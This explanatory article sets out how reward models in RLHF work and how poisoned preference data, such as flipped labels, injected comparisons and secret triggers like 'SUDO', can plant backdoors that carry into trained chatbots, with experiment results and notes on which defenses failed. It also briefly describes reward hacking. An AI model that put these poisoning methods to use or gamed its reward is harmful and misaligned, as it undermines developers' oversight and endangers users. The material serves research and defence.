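# Corrupted reward models and how their errors reach trained language models

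## What is a reward model, and who could corrupt one?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models late in a chatbot's training because they can't write down a rule for a tactful and useful reply, or pay people to grade every answer the chatbot produces as it trains. So they collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model on them, and use it to grade the rest of the answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

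The reward model's grades decide which answers the chatbot learns to give, so an error in the reward model can become a recurring error in the chatbot. Most such errors are accidental. But the judgments used to train the reward model often come from hired annotators and public downloads, and someone who controls a small part of them can introduce an error on purpose. Published experiments have produced opposite results on how much of that error reaches the finished chatbot.

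### From human judgments to a score

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and policy optimization. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) count four by treating the collection of judgments as a separate stage. Their division is more useful for studying attacks because many attackers would get in at that stage.

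Take a user who writes: "My neighbor's dog barks all night. How do I make it stop?"

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. A pretrained language model can continue a text but is bad at conversation, so developers train it to imitate example answers. Training minimizes −log π(y|x), averaged over the examples, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. After SFT, the model answers the dog question in the right format, but not reliably well.

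Developers then sample two answers to the same prompt. Answer A is to talk with the neighbor, keep a log of the noise and, if that fails, call the city. Answer B is to hide a sedative in a piece of meat. A human annotator picks A. Developers store the prompt, the chosen answer A and the rejected answer B as one comparison. A training set holds many comparisons. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports 44,000 in one part of HH-RLHF, a public collection from Anthropic, and 349,000 in Stanford Human Preferences, which comes from Reddit.

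To turn picks into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. It ties the probability that people prefer one answer to the difference between two scores:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and σ, the logistic function, converts any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of −0.8. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the prediction is that 88 annotators in 100 would pick A. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until the recorded picks become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

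L = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

For the dog comparison, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would be 2.13, and training would raise B's score and lower A's. The loss doesn't depend on why the annotator picked B, and a careless choice is recorded the same way as a malicious one.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to the dog question would not change it. A raw score therefore means little by itself. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one public reward model over several collections of comparisons for *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented training recipe from Amazon. The chosen answers in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23, while the *rejected* answers in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08. *Rufus-Air* warns against ranking the collections by these averages, because the scores have no common zero point.

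### From a score to a chatbot

In the last stage the language model goes by the name of "policy", and training changes it so that its answers score higher. The standard objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and it measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the SFT model. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers add the penalty because a reward model's scores are approximate at best, and even less accurate for answers unlike those in its training data.

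If A and B were the only possible answers, the best policy under this objective would have the reference policy's odds of A against B, multiplied by e^(score difference / β). Suppose the SFT model gives A 70 percent of the time and A scores 2 points higher than B. With β = 1, the best policy gives A about 94.5 percent of the time. A weaker penalty, β = 0.5, raises that to 99 percent, and a stronger one, β = 4, lowers it to 79 percent. If an attacker swapped the two scores, the best policy with β = 1 would give A only 24 percent of the time.

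Several methods pursue this goal or something close to it. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) draws answers from the policy, scores them, and shifts the policy toward answers that score higher than expected, limiting the size of each step. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), common in newer pipelines, estimates the expected score from other answers to the same prompt, whereas PPO trains a second network to estimate it, as *DéjàQ* (2026) explains. Best-of-N is cruder. It draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, either to show to the user or to train on. Baumgärtner and colleagues use N = 32, so the sedative answer would have to outscore 31 others to be kept. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, replacing the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

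In production, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers keep revising the comparisons and the reward models, so an attacker who misses one round of revision may get another chance.

### What an attacker might control

The least powerful attacker controls only the labels. This person is given a prompt and two answers, and can record the wrong one as better. A dishonest annotator could do this. In principle, so could anyone with many Reddit accounts, because the Stanford Human Preferences dataset takes its labels from upvotes and downvotes. A labels-only attacker cannot add new text, but can choose which comparisons to flip, so the false labels can follow a pattern. Baumgärtner and colleagues mention an earlier attack that flipped selected comparisons so that the reward model gave longer answers higher scores.

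An annotator who controls the prompts as well as the labels can do much more. Rando and Tramèr imagine one who writes harmful requests, ends each with a secret word such as "SUDO", and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. This is meant to plant a backdoor, so that the reward model ranks the sedative above the talk with the neighbor when the trigger is in the prompt and ranks them normally when it is not. The scenario is plausible because in Anthropic's collection a single annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the answers. Rando and Tramèr note that giving those two jobs to different people might make the process more robust. The trigger can also be an ordinary sentence, such as "I need an honest answer, no games," which Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. A small share of such comparisons is enough to corrupt the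 scores.

This annotator still has limits. The developer's model writes the answers, so the annotator can only choose between the two it produces. During policy optimization, the reward model, rather than the annotator, grades the answers. Rando and Tramèr also assume that the developer reuses the annotator's prompts at that stage. Otherwise, the trigger would not appear in the prompts used to train the policy.

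An attacker who can inject whole comparisons is not bound by the first limit. Baumgärtner and colleagues study this case, in which someone slips new records into a public dataset that developers then download. For the dog question, the attacker could write a pleasant, competent reply that praises one brand of earplugs, and pair it with the sedative answer as the rejected one. The label on that comparison is correct, because the earplug reply is better, so a reviewer who checks labels one at a time would pass it. Injection has a second advantage for the attacker, because developers often reuse the chosen answers as examples for SFT. The planted text then reaches the policy directly as well as through the reward model.

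The last kind of attacker controls the finished weights, either by training and publishing a reward model or by tampering with the file. Here there is no budget of comparisons to stay within, since the attacker can train the model on anything. Developers do depend on other people's weights. Chang and colleagues took all their rewards in the RLHF stage from a downloaded model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) relies on a sibling of that model for its main experiments. The Amazon recipe shows how the exposure shifts. Its developers used the prompts from HH-RLHF to train the policy but not the labels, so flipped labels in their copy would have had no effect on the rewards. A hidden fault in the Skywork weights would have entered every update. (Nothing in their results points to one.)

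Attackers in different positions can also attack the same model without knowing about each other. Sanderson and colleagues study this situation, in which one attacker poisons the SFT examples and another poisons the comparisons.

### Poisoning, noise and reward hacking

A reward model can be wrong without any attacker. Annotators get tired, misread things and disagree with each other. Even a clean reward model agrees with the human on only about 72 percent of unseen comparisons in the two datasets of Baumgärtner and colleagues. Rando and Tramèr get 73 percent and consider that very strong for their data. The disagreement comes partly from human inconsistency and partly from the reward model's own weakness, but the percentage alone does not show how much comes from each.

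Unlike poisoned labels, random errors aren't aimed at a particular result. Suppose annotators flip one label in ten by accident. The share of recorded picks for A over B falls from 88 percent to about 80, and a reward model that fits those picks closely will still score A higher, but by about 1.4 instead of 2. If an attacker instead places the same number of flips on prompts that contain the trigger, so that every such prompt has the wrong label, the model will score B higher on those prompts. The labels on all other prompts will be as good as they were before any flips. Counting wrong labels would not tell the two datasets apart. Researchers also study noise as a problem in its own right, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports tests on labels with simulated errors. Good results on that kind of test don't establish safety against someone who picks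 the errors to suit a goal.

Reward hacking can happen without an attacker or any wrong labels. Because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, optimizing against it pushes the policy toward answers that score well without being good. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, defines reward hacking as exploiting superficial patterns in place of real improvement. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes an experiment with no attacker in which one policy peaked at 803 on a separate "Gold" rating, then fell to 501 as optimization continued. By then, a policy trained against an off-the-shelf reward model scored higher, at 542, though it had never come near 803.

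Poisoning and reward hacking are related. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe their attack as a shortcut of the kind that reward hacking exploits, except that an adversary puts it there. In both cases, policy optimization pushes the model toward outputs that score highly. With poisoning, the attacker chooses which outputs those are, and can hide the effect by tying it to a trigger that ordinary prompts never contain.

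### Where learned reward models remain in use

For mathematics and programming, developers often don't need a learned score. A script compares the answer with the known solution or runs the program against tests, and returns 1 or 0. That number replaces r(x, y) in the objective above. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) documents the training of two of Nvidia's open models, in which a solution to a competitive-programming problem earns 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Some developers also drop the KL penalty. Z.ai did so for the reasoning stage of GLM-5, and the runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) have no KL term.

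Poisoned comparisons can't affect a rule-based reward. Sanderson and colleagues call GRPO essentially robust to poisoned comparisons because it uses rule-based rewards. This is true of the setup they have in mind, but GRPO can also use a learned reward model, as it did when Chang and colleagues ran it against the Skywork reward model. The protection therefore depends on the source of the reward rather than the choice of algorithm.

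Developers still use learned rewards for open-ended requests, such as the dog question, because no test suite can check the answers. Chang and colleagues leave these requests to the last of eight training stages because a learned reward is easy to game and they want to train against it only briefly. That stage still raised the policy's win rate from 38.6 to 53.0 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts with an AI judge. Nvidia's developers mix the two kinds of reward from the start and send each sample to a checker or a reward model according to its type. A reward model can also shape a released model indirectly. Nvidia's developers train a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and with newly collected comparisons, and then train Nemotron 3.5 Super to match the teacher's word choices on 20 percent of the prompts in one round and 30 percent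 in the next.

Some developers now use *generative* reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reads a conversation and two candidate answers, analyzes the answers' strengths and weaknesses, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's developers have stopped using conventional scalar reward models, which output only a score. They use rules and tests where those suffice, and for everything else they use a generative reward model that needs only a small set of human annotations. Z.ai kept both types for GLM-5, alongside fixed rules, because in its view scalar models give a steadier signal but are easier to exploit.

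Generative reward models can still be trained on comparisons, though. One common method, which *S2J* (2025) sets out as a formula, rewards the model with 1 when its verdict matches the recorded preference and 0 when it doesn't. If the label is flipped, the wrong verdict earns the 1. Nvidia trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on synthetic safety data, the HelpSteer3 dataset, and some of the votes in a public collection from the Arena website. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* then used the same mixture for its own RLHF.

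## How do poisoned comparisons change the scores a reward model gives?

During training, each comparison, honest or poisoned, slightly adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the score of the response recorded as better relative to the other. How far an attacker can move the scores depends on how large the adjustments from poisoned comparisons are and how many honest comparisons counteract them.

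### What one flipped label does

Let d be the score difference r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected), so that the loss on one comparison is −log σ(d). The derivative of this loss with respect to d is −σ(−d), where σ(−d) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the pick the annotator did *not* make. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

∇L = −σ(−d) · (∇r(x, y_chosen) − ∇r(x, y_rejected))

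Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor σ(−d) scales this change. In the dog example, talking with the neighbor (A) outscored the sedative (B) by 2 points, so the factor is 0.12. It is small because the reward model already predicts the annotator's pick.

If an attacker flips the label, B becomes the chosen answer and d becomes −2. The label now pushes toward B with strength σ(2) = 0.88, about seven times that of the honest label. In general the ratio is e^d, where d is the value under the honest label, so a false label on a pair that the model separates by 5 points pushes 148 times as hard as the true one. False labels push hardest on the pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, and offsetting one takes many honest comparisons of the same kind.

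Going from a push of 0.12 toward A to a push of 0.88 toward B is a change of exactly 1. The change would be 1 for any d, because σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, turn this into an identity. Flipping a comparison's label changes its gradient by

∇r(x, y_chosen) − ∇r(x, y_rejected)

where "chosen" and "rejected" refer to the labels before the flip.

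The identity is most useful when the reward is linear, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of fixed numbers describing the answer, called its features. The change is then the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. It doesn't depend on the weights, so it stays the same throughout training. An attacker who knows the features can therefore calculate each flip's contribution and add them up before training starts. The identity still holds in a full neural network, but the size and direction of the change vary as the parameters move, so the attacker's sums are right at only one setting of the parameters.

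Yang and colleagues limit their claim to the reward model. The claim guarantees nothing about the final policy, which comes from a separate optimization stage whose outcome depends on the optimizer, the KL penalty and the kind of policy. For example, in the experiments in *RLHFPoison* (2023), which flips labels to make a model write longer answers, a reward model that ranked safety comparisons more accurately did not necessarily produce a safer policy.

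### Why rare features are cheap to corrupt

The pushes eventually balance, and a very simple reward model shows where. Suppose that the two answers in a comparison differ in only one respect, such as whether they mention a certain brand. The reward is w if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. Each comparison that the feature wins pushes w up with strength σ(−w), and each one it loses pushes w down with strength σ(w). Training settles where the totals are equal:

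wins · σ(−w) = losses · σ(w)

Since σ(w) / σ(−w) = e^w, this gives

w = log(wins / losses)

The fitted weight is the log-odds of the feature's win share. If the feature wins half of its comparisons, w is 0.

Suppose a dataset has 40,000 honest comparisons. The brand appears in 200 of them and wins 100, so w = 0. An attacker then adds 2,000 poisoned comparisons that the brand wins, about 5 percent of the new total, much as in the attack that Baumgärtner and colleagues studied. The brand now has 2,100 wins and 100 losses, and w rises to log 21, or about 3.0. The reward model now predicts that people will prefer an answer with the brand to an otherwise identical answer without it 95 percent of the time.

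The same budget does much less to a common feature. One of the two answers is nearly always longer than the other, so treat length as present in all 40,000 comparisons. Say the longer answer wins 42 percent of them, which makes w equal to −0.32. If the attacker flips 2,000 labels, all from "shorter wins" to "longer wins", the share rises to 47 percent and w to −0.12. The reward model still prefers the shorter answer. Just to reach a tie, the attacker would have to flip 3,200 labels or inject 6,400 new wins. (An injected win only adds to one side, whereas a flip also takes a loss off the other.)

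Triggers are the extreme case. A trigger in the prompt is the same for both answers, so any points it adds to the score cancel out of the difference. But a combination, such as a harmful answer to a prompt containing "SUDO", can change the ranking. If no honest comparison contains the trigger, that combination has wins and no losses, so its weight, log(wins / 0), would be infinite. Real weights stay finite because developers stop training and often penalize large weights. With a penalty of w²/2 added to the total loss, 10 poisoned comparisons would give a weight of 1.6, 100 would give 3.4, and 1,000 would give 5.2. These numbers show only roughly how the weight grows, because a real network also needs examples to learn to recognize the trigger.

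A poison rate of about 5 percent moved the brand's weight by 3.0 but answer length's weight by only 0.2, because 200 honest comparisons contain the brand feature and 40,000 contain the length feature. The overall poison rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless one also knows what the attacker is trying to change. If the dataset grew to 400,000 comparisons and honest mentions of the brand stayed at 200, the same 2,000 injections would still give the brand a weight of 3.0, at a poison rate of half a percent.

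*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyzes attackers who inject whole comparisons to steer the entire learned policy to a target. As Yang and colleagues summarize its finding, the number of injected comparisons that such an attacker needs grows in proportion to the original dataset. Length behaves this way in the example above, since ten times the data would require ten times the injections. The result offers less reassurance about an attacker who only cares about one brand, because that attacker has much less to change.

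Unlike the one-feature model, real reward models don't keep a separate weight for each thing an answer might contain. Mentioning a brand may overlap with sounding like an advertisement, so honest comparisons without the brand can also raise or lower the score for mentioning it. An attack still needs fewer poisoned comparisons when the feature is rare, but a simple count of wins and losses doesn't give the exact number.

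### Why random errors do less damage

Random errors shrink score differences, as in the dog example. In the one-feature model, flipping each label at random with probability q changes a win share of p to p + q(1 − 2p). If q is below one half, this moves the share toward 50 percent without crossing it.

Randomly flipping 5 percent of the labels raises the longer answer's win share from 42 to 42.8 percent and its weight from −0.32 to −0.29. The attacker who flipped 5 percent in one direction raised the weight to −0.12. The brand wins half of its honest comparisons, so any number of random flips leaves its expected share at half. A small sample can still be lopsided by chance, but in a direction no one controls.

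The same thing happens with many features at once. Each flip shifts the gradient by some vector. If 100 flips have vectors of equal length pointing the same way, the combined shift is 100 times as long as the shift from one flip. If the vectors are at right angles to each other, the combined shift is only 10 times as long, because its length is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths.

Yang and colleagues use this geometry to prove that some attacks can't work. Their setting is DPO with a linear scoring rule, though the same vector arithmetic applies to a linear reward model. Let B be the length of the longest flip vector and μ the greatest similarity between any two of them, from 0 for right angles to 1 for parallel. Then K flips can never shift the gradient by more than

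B · √(K + μK(K − 1))

An attacker who needs a larger shift will fail no matter which comparisons they flip. The formula also shows that datasets are easy to attack when they contain many comparisons in which the two answers differ in the same way.

Finding the best set of flips is a hard search problem in general, so Yang and colleagues propose two approximate methods. They tested both on 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, after choosing 7 labels whose flips would produce the target and hiding that choice from the methods. Both methods found exactly those 7, the faster one in about a seventh of a millisecond. On their distance measure, the policy trained on the flipped labels was 0.224 from the clean policy and about 0.012 from the target policy. The test shows that the search is feasible, but not that an attacker can reach any target, because a solution was guaranteed to exist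 and the attacker knew the features.

Human error isn't always random. Yang and colleagues list systematic differences between annotators as one source of noise, and they note that research on noisy preferences usually assumes random corruption. If most annotators are swayed by flattery, their labels will be biased in the same direction, as an attacker's would be.

### Choosing which labels to flip

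In the brand example, the attacker could write new answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, study attackers who can only flip the labels on up to a fixed number of existing comparisons. The attacker tries to promote one target item above the others or demote it below them. In the main tests, the attacker had the hardest target for each goal, promoting the item that a clean reward model scored lowest or demoting the item it scored highest.

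Wu and colleagues propose two ways to choose the flips. The gradient-based way estimates how the trained reward model would respond to a small change in each label. If δ is the vector of label changes and θ the trained parameters, then

dθ/dδ = −H⁻¹ · d(∇L)/dδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. From this the attacker calculates how each label affects the target's score relative to the average score, and flips the labels with the largest estimated effect. The attacker doesn't know the random starting point of the developer's training run, so Wu and colleagues average the estimates over several starting points of their own.

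This method is principled but takes a lot of computation. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to use with a language model. Wu and colleagues tried a standard shortcut that avoids inverting H, but a single attack on a video-game dataset still took about 12 hours. Compressing the inputs to 20 numbers before running the attack worked much better on that dataset.

The other way is simple. To promote a target, the attacker flips the comparisons whose losing item is most similar to it, so that those items win. To demote a target, the attacker flips the comparisons whose winning item is most similar to it. Wu and colleagues call this "rank-by-distance". They measure similarity by the raw inputs, by a model's internal representation of them (an embedding), or by how close the items' scores are under a clean reward model. If the attacker uses the raw inputs, they don't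 need access to any model.

They tested these attacks on language-model safety data, simulated robots, Atari games and Amazon product reviews. The best attacks had these results when promoting a target:

| Setting | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety comparisons, Llama-7B reward model | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
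| Simulated robot, Hopper | 5% | over 60% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 10% | about 90% |
| Simulated robots, Reacher and Walker2D | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

Demotion was often somewhat easier than promotion in the robot tasks. In Hopper, rank-by-distance came close to 100 percent success by flipping 1 percent of the labels, or about a dozen of 1,250 pairs. The gradient-based attacks did best on the robot tasks once they could flip enough labels, but rank-by-distance was clearly better on the Amazon reviews with a neural network. The two kinds of attack performed about equally at promotion in the Atari games.

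The result on safety data is the most alarming but the least certain. PKU-SafeRLHF-30K has about 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3 percent is roughly 90 flips. Test accuracy barely changed. But Wu and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of the resources it required, and ran every other experiment five times. They attribute the high success rate to such data having relatively few distinct prompts and answers, so the same answers keep coming up. A target therefore has many near-copies in the dataset, and flipping them produces shifts in the same direction. A dataset with more varied prompts should be harder to attack with 90 flips, though the experiment doesn't show how much harder.

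The corrupted scores carried over to a trained policy in this setting. A policy trained with the clean reward model chose a randomly picked target answer less than 1 percent of the time. Flipping 1 percent of the labels raised this to 93 percent, and flipping 5 percent raised it to 99 percent. These figures measure how often the policy chooses one particular answer to a prompt, which is much narrower than a general change in behavior.

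A few dishonest annotators could corrupt that many labels. Wu and colleagues point to a safety dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs that came from only 70 annotators. If the work was spread evenly, 4 of them could poison nearly 6 percent of it. They could only choose comparisons from their own share, but in the robot and Atari tests, attacks lost effectiveness fairly slowly when the attacker saw only part of the dataset. Wu and colleagues recommend giving each annotator a small fraction of the data and having several people label each comparison, with the majority deciding.

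### Why the tested defenses mostly failed

Wu and colleagues also tried defenses other researchers had built for poisoned classifiers. None made a significant difference on the safety data with only 0.3 percent of labels flipped.

One of them, the loss-outlier defense, trains a reward model, removes the comparisons with the highest loss, and trains again. False labels start out with a high loss, but the brand example suggests that training can make that loss low. After training on 2,100 comparisons that the brand won and 100 that it lost, the loss is about 0.05 on each poisoned comparison and 3.1 on each honest comparison that the brand lost. The filter would remove those honest comparisons first, and after that nothing would push the brand's weight back down.

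A spectral defense looks for comparisons whose features are statistical outliers. It had little effect on the robot data and was the weakest of the three defenses tested on Atari. A flipped comparison still consists of two ordinary answers, so its features may not stand out much.

ALIBI, which uses techniques from differential privacy to make training less sensitive to individual labels, did best outside the language-model setting. On the Amazon reviews, with 10 percent of labels flipped, it cut the success rate of promotion from 100 to about 60 percent and that of demotion to about 40 percent. It also helped for two of the three robots but had no effect on the safety data. Wu and colleagues did not test a fourth method, Meta-Sift, on the safety data because it requires repeated training, which was impractical with a language model.

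### Getting the same effect with fewer flips

The budgets above come from particular attacks, and an attacker may be able to do the same damage with fewer changes. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) start from an existing attack and look for the smallest set of label changes that produces the same reward model.

Their method relies on a property of the loss. When the reward is linear in fixed features, the labels affect the fitted weights only through the sum, over all comparisons, of the label times the difference between the two answers' features. Two sets of labels that give the same sum therefore give the same reward model. Suppose there is one feature, and the preferred answer has 1 more unit of it in two comparisons and 2 more units in a third. Flipping the third label has the same effect as flipping the other two,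 so an attacker can flip one label instead of two.

With N comparisons and n features, the search for the cheapest equivalent looks like this:

minimize ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O)

Here θ_O holds the original probability that the first answer wins each comparison, θ_A holds the attacker's version, and ζ is the smaller change. Φ is the table of feature differences, with a row for each of the n features and a column for each of the N comparisons. Each entry of θ_O + ζ must also stay between 0 and 1. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. There are n equations for N unknowns, so an attacker has more room to reduce the change when comparisons far outnumber features.

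Real labels usually take one of two values, so the method rounds its solution at the end, and the match is no longer exact. On artificial data, the method reduced the number of flipped labels once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. Kusaka and colleagues compared random flips with flips aimed at a particular feature and found that the reduction grew faster with dataset size for random flips. This fits the view that most random flips are unnecessary, since a few well-placed ones can reproduce their effect on the reward model.

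They then applied the method, on three language models, to the length attack from *RLHFPoison*, which flipped 5 percent of the labels. The method reduced the number of flips by 8 to 13 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) and by 20 to 30 percent on HH-RLHF (160,800 comparisons). The reduction grew steadily with the number of comparisons per feature, from 8.2 percent at 14 to 30.4 percent at 52. There was no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which had fewer training comparisons than features.

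The reduced version of the attack was sometimes weaker. With the smallest model on HH-RLHF, it increased answer length by only 27 percent, compared with 55 percent for the original. These runs used DPO and updated the whole network, whereas the theory assumes a linear reward on fixed features. They therefore show that the method can work outside the theory's assumptions, but they don't directly test a separate reward model.

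The theory implies that, among reward models with fixed features, those with more features take at least as much poisoning to steer to the same set of scores. Kusaka and colleagues therefore suggest that larger feature sets make models more robust. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that a linear model of the Amazon reviews was harder to poison than a more flexible neural network. To succeed every time, the attack needed 10 percent of the labels against the linear model and 5 percent against the network.

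The attackers in the two papers have different goals, though. Kusaka and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to reproduce a complete set of scores and has more to get right when there are extra features. The attacker in the Amazon experiment only needs to raise one item's score. A flexible network can raise the scores of that item and similar ones without changing much else, so fewer honest comparisons counteract the change.

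## What happens when a reward model learns a secret trigger?

A secret trigger is about as rare as a feature can be, so it should be easy to plant. The first published attacks of this kind succeeded nearly every time. When Rando and Tramèr tried a harder version of the attack on real preference data, the reward model was again easy to corrupt, but the policy trained against it often stayed safe.

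### The first demonstrations

*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who publishes a reward model together with the training code and waits for someone to fine-tune a language model with them. The test used IMDB, a collection of 50,000 labeled movie reviews. Shi and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small text classifier, as the reward model, with a poison rate of 10 percent and the nonsense word "cf" as the trigger. They then used it to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to say whether a review was positive or negative.

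The backdoor persisted through both stages. The reward model had an attack success rate of 97.2 percent, and its clean accuracy was 92.5 percent, compared with 92.7 percent without the attack. For GPT-2, the attack success rate was 98.4 percent, and clean accuracy fell from 93.8 to 92.6 percent. In one example, a reviewer calls a film idiotic, and GPT-2 answers "negative" when the prompt asks for the emotion of the text but "positive" when it asks for the "cf emotion".

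This task was unusually easy to attack. It has only two possible answers, so GPT-2 will produce the wrong one often enough during training for the reward model to reinforce it. But a chatbot that has learned to refuse harmful requests may almost never produce the answer that a corrupted reward model rewards. The attacker also controlled the whole training process, which no annotator does.

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about whether reward models can match answers to similar-looking prompts, but an appendix reports a backdoor test that altered a much smaller share of the training data. The test used four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing. Shen, Chen and colleagues modified 1 percent of each training set by inserting either "GOOD!" or "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!" into answers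 and labeling those answers as preferred.

They then inserted the same phrase into answers that people had rejected and counted how often the reward model ranked the altered answers first. Averaged over the datasets, a reward model built on LLaMA-7B ranked them first 85.5 percent of the time with the word and 88.4 percent with the sentence. The rates were about the same for a far smaller GPT-2 reward model. Without poisoning, the LLaMA model misjudged about 25 percent of ordinary comparisons. Poisoning lowered its accuracy on comparisons without the trigger by less than one point, and the GPT-2 model's by about two.

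Here the trigger is in the answer, so it works like the brand in the earlier example. A policy trained against such a reward model could earn extra reward by telling every user they had asked a good question, though someone would soon notice. Shen and colleagues did not test whether this would happen, because they did not train a policy on the backdoored reward models. They doubted that the attack was practical because most institutions select and guard their data carefully, but that reason applies less to developers who download public comparisons.

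### Reversing a reward model's judgment

Rando and Tramèr wanted a backdoor that would work on any harmful request, which they call a universal jailbreak backdoor. They contrast it with an earlier attack on supervised training that needed only about 100 poisoned examples but planted a specific behavior, such as negative remarks about a chosen subject. Their attacker is the annotator who ends harmful requests with "SUDO" and prefers the more harmful answer. The aim is for the reward model to satisfy two conditions at once:

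r(p, harmless) > r(p, harmful)

r(p + trigger, harmless) < r(p + trigger, harmful)

Hiring annotators would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by editing the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 training comparisons. They took a random subset, added "SUDO" to the end of each prompt, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on the chosen answers, then added a layer that outputs a score and trained them as reward models.

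Every reward model was tested on the same 2,200 or so comparisons, with and without the trigger. The table gives the percentage in which each model scored the harmless answer higher.

| Poison rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
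| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

The smallest number of corrupted comparisons tested was 212. (The paper's tables give this as 0.5 percent of the data, which fits the arithmetic, though its text once says 0.05 percent.) That was enough to push accuracy on prompts with the trigger well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The 7B model's accuracy on prompts without the trigger didn't fall, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

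For a reward model that normally ranks 74 percent of comparisons correctly, an attacker can realistically aim to lower accuracy to 26 percent rather than zero, because a trigger that reverses every ranking also corrects the model's former mistakes. At a poison rate of 10 percent, the 7B model's accuracy with the trigger was 27.2 percent. The reversal was almost complete, which explains why raising the rate from 5 to 10 percent lowered accuracy so little. The first 212 poisoned comparisons had already caused about two-thirds of the drop.

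At least at the lower poison rates, you can't tell from accuracy alone whether the trigger reverses the reward model's judgment or scrambles it. If "SUDO" only confused the model, accuracy would fall toward 50 percent, and a bias toward certain answers could push it below that. Rando and Tramèr therefore plotted the score margin, which is the harmless answer's score minus the harmful one's. Each point represents one test conversation, with the margin without the trigger on the horizontal axis and the margin with it on the vertical axis.

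For an unpoisoned model, the points form a rising band because each conversation has nearly the same margin with and without the trigger. Poisoning tilted the band downward, more strongly as the poison rate rose, whereas scrambling the model's judgment would have produced a shapeless cloud. The conversations in which the reward model had most favored the harmless answer became those in which it most favored the harmful one. The model still used what it had learned about harm, but with the sign reversed. Because it already had a measure of harmfulness, it only had to learn when to reverse it, which helps explain how a few hundred examples could affect prompts that the attacker never wrote.

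### What made little difference

Rando and Tramèr repeated the reward-model experiment with six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, a row of question marks, a meaningless string of symbols, and "BeHarmfulNow", which describes the behavior it's meant to cause. All produced similar trends. The trigger's meaning didn't matter, presumably because the reward model learns how to respond to it from the swapped labels.

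Model size made no clear difference either. The 13B model was slightly more accurate than the smaller model on ordinary prompts, but the trigger reversed both models' rankings at about the same poison rates. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Rando and Tramèr say testing larger models would be necessary.

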